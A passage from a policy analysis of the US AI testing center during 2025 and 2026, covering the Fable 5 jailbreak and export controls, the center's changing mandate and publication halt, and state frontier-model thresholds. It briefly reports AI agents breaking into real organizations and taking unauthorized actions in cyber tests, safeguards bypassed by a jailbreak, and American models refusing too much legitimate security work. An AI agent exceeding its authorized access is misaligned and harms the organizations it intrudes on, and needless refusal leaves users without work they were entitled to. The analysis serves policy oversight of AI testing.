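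The center probably had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to show that it had already solved the problem, but the center and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic made more changes, and agency heads gradually approved. If this is accurate, the center's tests delayed the models' return and changed the safeguards they came back with. This is the clearest reported example of the center's evidence affecting a government decision about an American model, but the account rests on one anonymous official with an interest in making the process look rigorous.

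Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still let one technique through. But if the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, their opinion was a poor argument for taking Fable 5 off the market. The center hasn't published its findings, so outsiders have only the summaries from the company and the official.

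### The missing comparison

Whether the jailbreak was dangerous depends on how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic tested this on the flaws in Amazon's report. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter against the controls that made a similar point about other models, according to The Decoder.

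Anthropic was defending its own product, and it used a few flaws that turned out to be easy. Weaker models' success on easy flaws doesn't show how much Amazon's technique would have helped with hard ones. The center could have checked by giving the same held-out hacking tasks to Mythos 5, to Fable 5 with and without the jailbreak, and to the best unrestricted rival. Suppose Mythos 5 solved 70 percent and the rival solved 45 percent. The jailbreak would have given attackers almost nothing new if the jailbroken Fable 5 solved 46 percent, but the safeguards would barely have mattered if it solved 65 percent.

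BIS could turn this comparison into a threshold, for example by restricting any model that, with a known jailbreak, scores more than 10 points above the best unrestricted model. The cyber benchmark that the center used for DeepSeek V4 Pro had 285 challenges. With that many, the difference between two scores near 45 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to distinguish the two outcomes above but not to decide cases near the threshold.

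Anthropic has proposed a broader scale and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The proposal is sensible, but the companies would be grading flaws in their own products unless a body like the center did the scoring.

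The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help, and repeated attempts would also give its monitors more chances to notice the attacker. Officials haven't said what blocking rate they required, so another developer can't tell whether 99 percent would be enough.

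### The senators' letter

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials. They accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but objected to standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). They argued that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statutory framework and offered to work on one, but didn't propose a threshold.

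Several of their nine questions concerned evidence. They asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is a national security risk, what roles the center and other agencies play, and whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an unacceptable capability, and how officials would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable models. Other questions covered a company's right to submit technical evidence and to appeal, and the legal authority to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls.

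The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No public reply is known. The framework that the government later refused to release probably contains part of the answer to their first question.

### Speed, secrecy and an invisible line

Deciding model by model has a reasonable defense. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived, while BIS's 2024 reporting rule was still unfinished four months after it was proposed. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for a rule would have been reckless. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that easily broken safeguards on such a model could pose risks large enough that the government would intervene if another technology posed them. An is-informed letter is fast because, as Kessler explained, it doesn't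 need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials may also have had intelligence about Chinese access that they couldn't publish.

Urgency justifies acting before giving reasons, but Lutnick had 18 days to give them afterwards, and the urgency ended when the controls were lifted. BIS also had a faster option than an ordinary rule. Mayer Brown suggested that once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations. Every developer would then have seen the same threshold. Even if the government had secret intelligence about one customer, BIS could have described the dangerous capability without revealing who had tried to get it.

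Developers who don't know where the threshold is have a reason to stay well short of it. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The senators pointed out that when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. They worried that customers would switch to Chinese models for the same reason, or because an American model might suddenly become unavailable.

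Customers had no notice of the suspension and no say in it. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might be sending requests to the two models, since a foreign employee's use of one could count as an export. Spencer Fane noted that most contracts cover short outages and permanent loss of service, but little in between, such as an 18-day suspension.

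The episode could also change what developers let the center see. Companies now have a reason not to lend it models without safeguards, because they know the same department can take those models off the market. Kessler's warning and Anthropic's promises after the dispute push toward more sharing. Anthropic offered earlier access to its models and safeguards, its own engineers to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their tests. This help would let the center draw out a model's best performance, but it would also make the center more dependent on the company it was testing. A published threshold would make sharing less risky, because a developer could work out beforehand which results might get its model taken off the market.

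## How the changes of mandate in 2025 and 2026 altered the evidence

The center seems to have tested Fable 5 before the government restricted the model, but it published nothing about it. In 2024 it had published long reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within a month of each model's release. In between, the Commerce Secretary gave the center a new mandate and name in June 2025, and a year later White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. However, the reports on American models had stopped before either change.

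### The founding aims

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and by that December more than 280 organizations had joined its consortium, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the center's early job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

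The center interpreted this broadly. Its 2024 tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of a model's safeguards. It presumably tested AI development out of concern that a model able to improve other models could speed up progress in every dangerous skill. Its guidelines for developers had reached a second public draft before the renaming.

### The mandate of June 2025

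On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new mandate, complaining that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The center had never been able to impose standards, so his statement concerned political direction and had no legal effect.

Lutnick kept most of the testing work. The center stayed inside NIST and continued to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to test for cyber and biological risks with help from other agencies. It also kept some of its best-known staff. According to Transformer, its head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

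The Commerce Department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The official description no longer names AI development or models that evade human control, though President Biden's 2023 order had included evading human control in its definition of a dangerous model. The wording doesn't exclude either subject, but the center's 2026 reports on Chinese models gave scores for hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and none for the ability to do AI research. The center's guidance work also narrowed, from reducing the risks of AI to measuring and improving its security.

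The word "demonstrable" matters for legal thresholds because legislators often want to act before a danger has materialized. A center that concentrates on risks someone has already demonstrated will have little evidence to offer them on newer ones. Loss of control, for example, was missing from the 2025 list. The center returned to the subject in October 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organizations, when it helped write guidance on such incidents. That guidance doesn't measure how likely any model is to escape.

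Most of the additions concerned other countries, which appear in three of the six duties on Lutnick's list. The center was to assess the state of international competition and rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in those systems, and defend American companies against foreign regulation. It therefore had to measure American models while also promoting the companies that make them.

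Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie reported that the group welcomed the continuation of the center's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's reading fits the tests better, since the center kept running the same kinds of cyber and biology tests with the same developers. Carvao's fits what the public has been able to see since then, although the loss of public accountability doesn't follow from Lutnick's statement, which doesn't mention publication.

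### The AI Action Plan

The following month, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the plan asked the center to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models in partnership with their developers. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised this part because the White House had recognized that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. The plan also asked the center to help make AI part of the standards and practices of teams that respond to cyberattacks.

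Of the center's tasks, studying Chinese models produced the most public evidence. According to the law firm Steptoe, the center was to study them for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". It appears to have received no matching instruction to publish its findings on American models.

Steptoe pointed out that the center cannot issue regulations but that its findings could prompt them, particularly where an existing regulator already has authority over the risk. This is probably the most realistic way for a federal test to lead to a federal rule, but it depends on published findings. For example, a regulator could restrict the use of DeepSeek's agents in power plants, citing the center's finding that they were easy to hijack. The public evidence since 2025 therefore supports rules about foreign models much better than rules about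 the American models that most legal thresholds are meant to cover.

In March 2026 the center also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, choose benchmarks and test models in real government work, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. GSA was separately drafting a contract clause that would give the government the right to test suppliers' models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Unlike the center's voluntary agreements, a contract can make passing a test a condition of payment. If GSA used the center's tests this way, they would have a legal effect on American developers without any new statute. A GSA spokesman didn't answer FedScoop's question about whether the assessments would be public.

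### From April to June 2026

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, the center's new director, to resign after four days in the post. His past work at Anthropic was a fair concern, since the center tests Anthropic's models. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of it, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is no sign that his removal affected the center's measurements. Its staff tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that month and published the results on 1 May.

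Four days later NIST announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the same article, White House officials then told the center to take the announcement down while the administration finished the executive order on frontier models. The testing doesn't seem to have stopped, but the public lost an official statement that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with weaker safeguards. News reports such as Edwards's still include those facts, but a legislator would have preferred to cite NIST.

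In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order, which created the classified cyber threshold, no more than about a week earlier. The Hindustan Times article, which relied on unnamed people, described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Some were upset with him and thought the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The White House had just published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the center.

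Burns's successor, Chris Fall, ran the center during the Fable 5 dispute but resigned after a few months in the job. The center has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is filling in, according to AP.

### What the center published after the halt

The halt did not last long for Chinese models. The center finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released its report on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Joint results on Kimi K3 followed later that month, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September. It is unclear from the reporting whether officials meant the halt to cover only American models or had relaxed it by mid-July.

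The GLM-5.2 report also contains scores for American models, which the center ran as references with the companies' own filters off.

| Model | ExploitBench (percent of possible points) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (percent solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

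The figures after the plus-or-minus signs are standard errors. Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks, but the gap between them on the hacking puzzles is small enough to be due to chance. The center published these results five weeks after officials told it to stop, and they are the kind of measurement that a cyber threshold needs.

But the center had chosen these models for comparison with a Chinese one, and its table of scores leaves out the models that officials were making decisions about. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are missing, though they had been out for a month when the center finished the report, and so is GPT-5.6, whose release the government had asked OpenAI to limit.

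The center was still publishing some work when AP reported in November that it had "stopped publishing its research". It had released guidance on incidents three weeks earlier, and on 24 November NIST published the center's draft on uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February. However, no assessment of a particular model after September's is known. Legislators can still learn from the center how to measure a dangerous ability, but no longer how much of it the latest American models have.

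### Reasons for the halt and objections to it

The officials behind the halt haven't explained it publicly, but there were good reasons for it. One is that public scores can reveal a secret threshold. If the NSA had designated Mythos Preview as a covered frontier model but not GPT-5.5, and this had leaked, anyone with the table above could have inferred that the classified line fell between 41 and 57 percent on a test like ExploitBench. Officials also had reason to avoid the center describing a model as unremarkable a week before the NSA restricted it.

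Neither reason supports a permanent halt. The reported instruction was to stop while the government implemented the executive order, and officials finished the order's framework by 1 August. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with the center's July report, because someone in the government decided that hacking scores for three American models were safe to publish. A delay until after a model's release or the NSA's decision would have solved most of the problem.

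Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He fully accepted the NSA's role and called its expertise critical, but asked that the center be allowed to work alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible", to publish. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the center had used its reports to warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His letter was gentler than the press release announcing it, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

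Both of the center's reports that Budd cited were about DeepSeek, so the three reports on Chinese models that followed gave him much of what he wanted. There is no evidence that his letter caused them. His argument about helping researchers applies equally to American models, but he got very little on those.

OpenAI also defended the center. In early June it called for the center to get more money and responsibility, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. Companies rarely ask for a stronger examiner, but OpenAI was choosing between the center, which can't block a release, and security agencies that might judge a model too risky and delay its release. Its support is good evidence that developers find the tests useful, but weaker evidence that the tests are demanding. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, worried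 instead that overzealous testing would slow companies down no matter who ran it.

### A third name and a second boss

The renaming in autumn 2026 changed much less than the one in 2025. The executive order of 29 September argued that current systems represent "a new era of Super Intelligence", in a passage reprinted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By the next afternoon NIST had retitled its main page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The center's own page kept the 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", though the center now works with "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory.

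The change in reporting lines could matter more. The center's staff were to report informally to a White House office that AP did not name. One candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, though no source confirms this. According to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. When AP asked about the center, the White House didn't answer its specific questions and pointed to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

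The Fable 5 dispute supports the view that the arrangement will make the center more prominent, because the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the first decision. If its staff had been reporting to one of the president's advisers, someone involved in the decision might have known how Fable 5 compared with its rivals.

Critics fear that findings will be altered or muted. Nobody has reported an altered finding, but muting is harder to rule out because outsiders can't distinguish it from ordinary confidentiality. The informal arrangement makes this worse, since a formal transfer would come with a document setting out who can see drafts and who can stop a report, and Congress could ask for it. NIST's records are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, while those of White House offices that only advise the president generally aren't.

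Britain's experience suggests that a government testing body can have influence and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer. UK AISI still published its account of the agents' unauthorized actions in its own cyber tests.

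UK AISI had trouble getting access to models in September, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from it and the White House reportedly asked companies to hold back others. But by October it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country that relies on other people's technology can't count on such access being permanent. CAISI is less likely to lose access, because the companies it tests are subject to its own government.

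### The budget

Published figures for the center's budget differ because only some include a loan. AP reports $10 million, the amount Congress provides each year. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026, which adds half of a $10 million loan that the center is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' computer systems. When it runs out, the center's budget will return to $10 million unless Congress acts.

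The comparisons with Britain also agree once the loan is counted. AP put the center's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, and Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one. A British budget of about $85 million fits both, since it is 8.5 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, so it has up to 1.9 times as much money per person. That money can pay for outside experts and for the computing time to run a test a hundred times instead of ten.

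The center's initial budget in March 2024 was also $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project page. This means Lutnick and the White House added Chinese models, foreign influence, international competition and help for federal buyers to its work without increasing its regular funding. That could explain part of the shift in what the center publishes, even if nobody ordered it. The center can report on a downloadable Chinese model without negotiating with the developer, and a small staff can probably finish several such reports in the time it takes to agree on the wording of one about an unreleased American model.

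### Telling the two changes apart

The center published its last report devoted to an American model on 18 December 2024, a month before Trump took office and almost six months before Lutnick announced the new mandate. The gap in such reports therefore began under the center's old name. The 2025 mandate can't have started it, though it gave the center little reason to end it. The mandate and the Action Plan more clearly explain the rise in reports on Chinese models, of which the center published three in the year before the halt.

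The center published three more reports in the three and a half months after the halt, so the halt had no visible effect on the number of reports. But it may have kept the center from publishing reports on American models in the summer of 2026, when officials were setting a cyber threshold and restricting models by name. It is impossible to know how much the center would have published, since it had published no such report in the previous 18 months. After the halt, though, its staff were under instruction and could no longer choose to publish one on their own.

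The 2025 mandate accounts for most of the differences between the first and second periods in the table, but not for the end of the American reports. The differences between the second and third periods come from the halt, the changes of director and the closer ties to the White House.

| | US AISI, to June 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to the June 2026 halt | CAISI and CAISSI since the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
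| Subjects tested | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Hacking, biology and chemistry; also the cost, security and political content of Chinese models | Officially the same; published tests mostly on hacking, general ability and safeguards |
| Reports on particular models | Two, both American | Three, all Chinese | Three, all Chinese, with some American models for comparison |
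| Guidance on methods | Draft guidelines for developers | Drafts and papers on benchmarks and statistics | Incident practices and a draft on uplift studies |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly, from February 2024 | Collin Burns for four days in April 2026, then Chris Fall | Fall until he resigned, then the head of NIST as acting director |
| Reporting line | NIST and the Commerce Secretary | NIST and the Commerce Secretary | The same on paper, with a request to report informally to a White House office |
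| Main known users of the findings | Developers, partner agencies, outside researchers | Developers, federal buyers, businesses considering Chinese models | Officials handling the Fable 5 dispute, developers, congressional committees concerned with China |

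## State laws and congressional bills that could use federal test results

California, New York and Illinois have frontier model laws that use training compute and revenue to decide which developers they cover. Their legislatures can change those thresholds, but they can't see the scores that CAISI keeps private, so they would have to rely on what it publishes. Congress could change this through a bill that would have CAISI write a public definition of a frontier system, or a longer draft that would have it license outside auditors.

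### Two figures in three states

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

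Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only large developers, those above a revenue threshold, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize the results of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The threshold therefore largely determines what the public learns about a model's dangers. A start-up that earned $50 million last year could train the country's most capable hacking model this year without having to publish any test results.

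The legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53's opening findings, writing that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary. This seems to have partly happened already with GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, earned far less than $500 million in the year before releasing it.

New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds. It originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

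Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit checks the developer's conduct, so a developer could pass it even if its model were extremely dangerous.

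| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations | closely tracks the other two |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | more than $500 million a year | more than $500 million a year | closely tracks the other two |
| Who recommends changes | Department of Technology | an office in the Department of Financial Services | unclear |
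| First recommendations due | 1 January 2027, then every year | 1 January 2028, then every year | unclear |
| Evidence they must consider | recent evidence and developments, plus five listed factors | no list | unclear |

Legal summaries of the Illinois law focus on the audits, and it's unclear whether anyone has to review its thresholds regularly. If nobody does, the three laws could end up with different thresholds. A revision to California's law might exempt a developer there while leaving its duties in Illinois unchanged.

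In California and New York, state officials can recommend new figures, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In New York, the new office can write rules to carry out the act, but the thresholds are in the statute itself, so a rule probably can't change them. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, calls for the office to include "recommended updates" in its annual report, if it has any. It doesn't specify what evidence they should rest on, so the office could cite the center's tests or ignore them.

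The state laws also contain a kind of capability threshold, which the developers write themselves. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company must follow that framework. In California the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A federal test could therefore matter without any change to the 10^26 figure. If the center found that a model could carry out attacks that its developer had publicly ruled out, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The developer would have a defense if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General would also need to know about the finding, and the center doesn't publish that kind of result for new American models.

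### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and report to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The California Department of Technology has begun the review. It invited comments through an online form and said it would consider only those received before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to share them publicly with the writers' names, but no published comments or recommendations are known. In August, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline and showed no filed report.

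Federal tests can count as evidence in the review, although the statute doesn't mention them. The department must assess "recent evidence and developments", which covers a published evaluation, and it must consider comments from "governmental entities", which would include the center. No public document from the review cites one of the center's tests. The department also asked people not to put confidential information in the form, so the center could not have used it to submit private scores.

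Commenters could have cited the center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a month before the comment form closed. The reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later, and Trump signed the order creating the classified cyber threshold one day after the form closed. The department can still consider all of this on its own initiative, because its duty to assess recent evidence doesn't depend on the comments.

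The department must also take five things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations.
2. Comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them.
4. How complicated it is to work out whether the law covers a model or developer.
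5. Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third and fourth factors favor compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. The fifth favors test results, because outsiders can test a released model but usually can't check how much computing power went into it. A combined rule that used compute to determine who must submit to testing would be more complicated than the present law, and the department would need a tester.

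The first factor goes further than the others because it requires the department to match a definition adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as doing so suits SB 53's purposes. There is currently little to match. The unenforced export rule on model weights still contains a 10^26 threshold, but it was meant to keep foreign parties from obtaining American models. California's department can't copy the National Security Agency's cyber threshold because it is classified.

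The department's job is also to make sure the term "frontier model" covers only models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That depends on how a model ranks against others, which is not the main concern of most people who worry about dangerous models. As companies train larger models, more models that are no longer near the frontier will exceed the 10^26 threshold. The obvious response is to raise the threshold, although catching dangerous models would probably require lowering it. The center's estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones bear directly on rank but are much less useful for deciding where danger begins.

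Before the legislature passed SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI commented on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), an expert report that shaped the law. The institute warned about outdated thresholds, citing more efficient training and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one.

SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run together with those for later modifications, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but it's debatable whether a company has to count training that someone else did. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the threshold, although the company performed less than a fifth of the operations.

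An article in Lawfare used Airbnb, which relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen, to show how the cumulative count could make a travel company a frontier developer. Without that count, companies such as Cursor, which makes coding software, could avoid the law by building on open-weight models. The article recommended counting all the compute behind a model but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. That seems sensible, and it doesn't require testing what the models can do. However, the article overstated the department's power, because the department can recommend this change but cannot make it.

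States could adopt the center's guidance into law more easily than its test scores. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. New York's office has the same power. The October 2026 guidance that NIST wrote with two security agencies asks developers to report incidents to the center, so it is a natural candidate, though either state would first have to compare the details. If California accepted it, a developer that chose to follow the guidance and then failed to report an incident would violate state law, even though the guidance itself is voluntary. This would affect how developers report incidents, but not which models the law covers.

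### Six invented models

Suppose the center knew the training compute of six models and tested them on 100 held-out hacking tasks that experts had agreed represented serious attacks. A model would pass if it solved at least half of the tasks.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Passes the dangerous-capability test? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^25 | no |
| B | 4 × 10^25 | yes |
| C | 8 × 10^25 | no |
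| D | 1.5 × 10^26 | no |
| E | 3 × 10^26 | yes |
| F | 6 × 10^26 | yes |

A threshold of 10^26 covers E and F, two of the three dangerous models, but misses the third, B. It also covers D, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Officials could compare this threshold with a lower and a higher one.

| Threshold | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
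| 3 × 10^25 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On these results, 10^26 is a poor threshold, because raising it to 2 × 10^26 would exempt D without missing another dangerous model. Lowering it to 3 × 10^25 would cover B, which is dangerous, but also C and D, which are harmless. Officials who think that missing a dangerous model is more than twice as bad as covering a harmless one should lower the threshold, and the others should raise it. The choice depends partly on what the law requires. Covering C and D does little harm if developers only have to publish a few documents, but much more if they have to wait months for permission to release a model.

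The result could also easily change. Suppose D had solved 46 of the 100 tasks. The standard error is about 5 points, so D could easily be as capable as a model that passed. If the testers retested D with better prompts and it solved 55, four of the six models would count as dangerous. The 10^26 threshold would then cover three of them and no harmless models, while 2 × 10^26 would miss both B and D. A few more days of testing one model would change 10^26 from the worst of the three thresholds to a reasonable one.

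Six models are also too few to determine an exact threshold. Any value between 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 gives the same counts as 2 × 10^26, so legislators would need another reason to pick a number in that range, such as a preference for round numbers.

Officials would want to know why B was so capable. If its developer had found a more efficient way to train, others would probably follow, and that would be a good argument for lowering the threshold. If the developer had distilled B from F, the legislature could keep the threshold and change how the law applies, for example by covering any model trained largely on a covered model's answers. SB 53 counts the operations used to train and modify B, but it doesn't explicitly count those used to train F.

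The choice of models matters as much as the scores. If only the largest companies had volunteered, the table might have contained just D, E and F. Officials would have seen one harmless model and two dangerous ones above the threshold and had some reason to raise it, but they would not have learned about B from the table.

### Gaps in the center's public results

Of the center's public reports, the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closest to filling in such a table, with cyber scores for that model and three American ones. If a legislator set the passing mark at 40 percent on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview would pass easily and GLM-5.2 would fail, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would be too close to call.

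The 40 percent mark is arbitrary, because the center hasn't published any score at which it considers a model dangerous. The center also doesn't report training compute, so the legislator could not tell whether any of the four models exceeded 10^26 operations. None of the four came from a small American developer.

Outside estimates of training compute could supply some of the missing information. Epoch AI, whose count of large models the Commerce Department cited in 2024, is one possible source. But estimates for closed models can be rough, since developers often disclose little about their training. If an estimate for B could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, B's compute might be anywhere from about 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, and officials could not be sure that it was below the threshold.

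The center could help without embarrassing any company by asking developers for their compute figures in confidence and publishing only how many tested models passed and failed on each side of the 10^26 threshold. Readers would learn whether dangerous models were appearing below it, which is what a state legislature most needs to know. The center would still have to choose a passing mark. If a category had only a few models, someone might guess which ones they were, but the center could wait to publish until it had more.

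New York may be able to collect the compute figures itself. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and a rule requiring large developers to report the compute and test results of each new model seems to fit. The rule still might not cover small developers like the one that made B, because a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer under the act.

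State laws already allow California's Attorney General and emergency office to send incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office to pass them to other government bodies. Those laws can't require CAISI to send anything back.

California may eventually produce its own test evidence. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from four outside experts, including Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the center. The experts want California to set safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also suggest letting state officials assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

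Assigned auditors would probably be more independent than hired ones. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. None of the recommendations in the two news accounts would change the 10^26 or $500 million figures. One would make developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, which wouldn't reveal a model's total training compute. Legislators can start proposing bills when they return on 7 December, so any state testing program is still some way off.

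### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The bill that has made the most progress in Congress would give the center a role in defining frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The full House is not known to have voted on it, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

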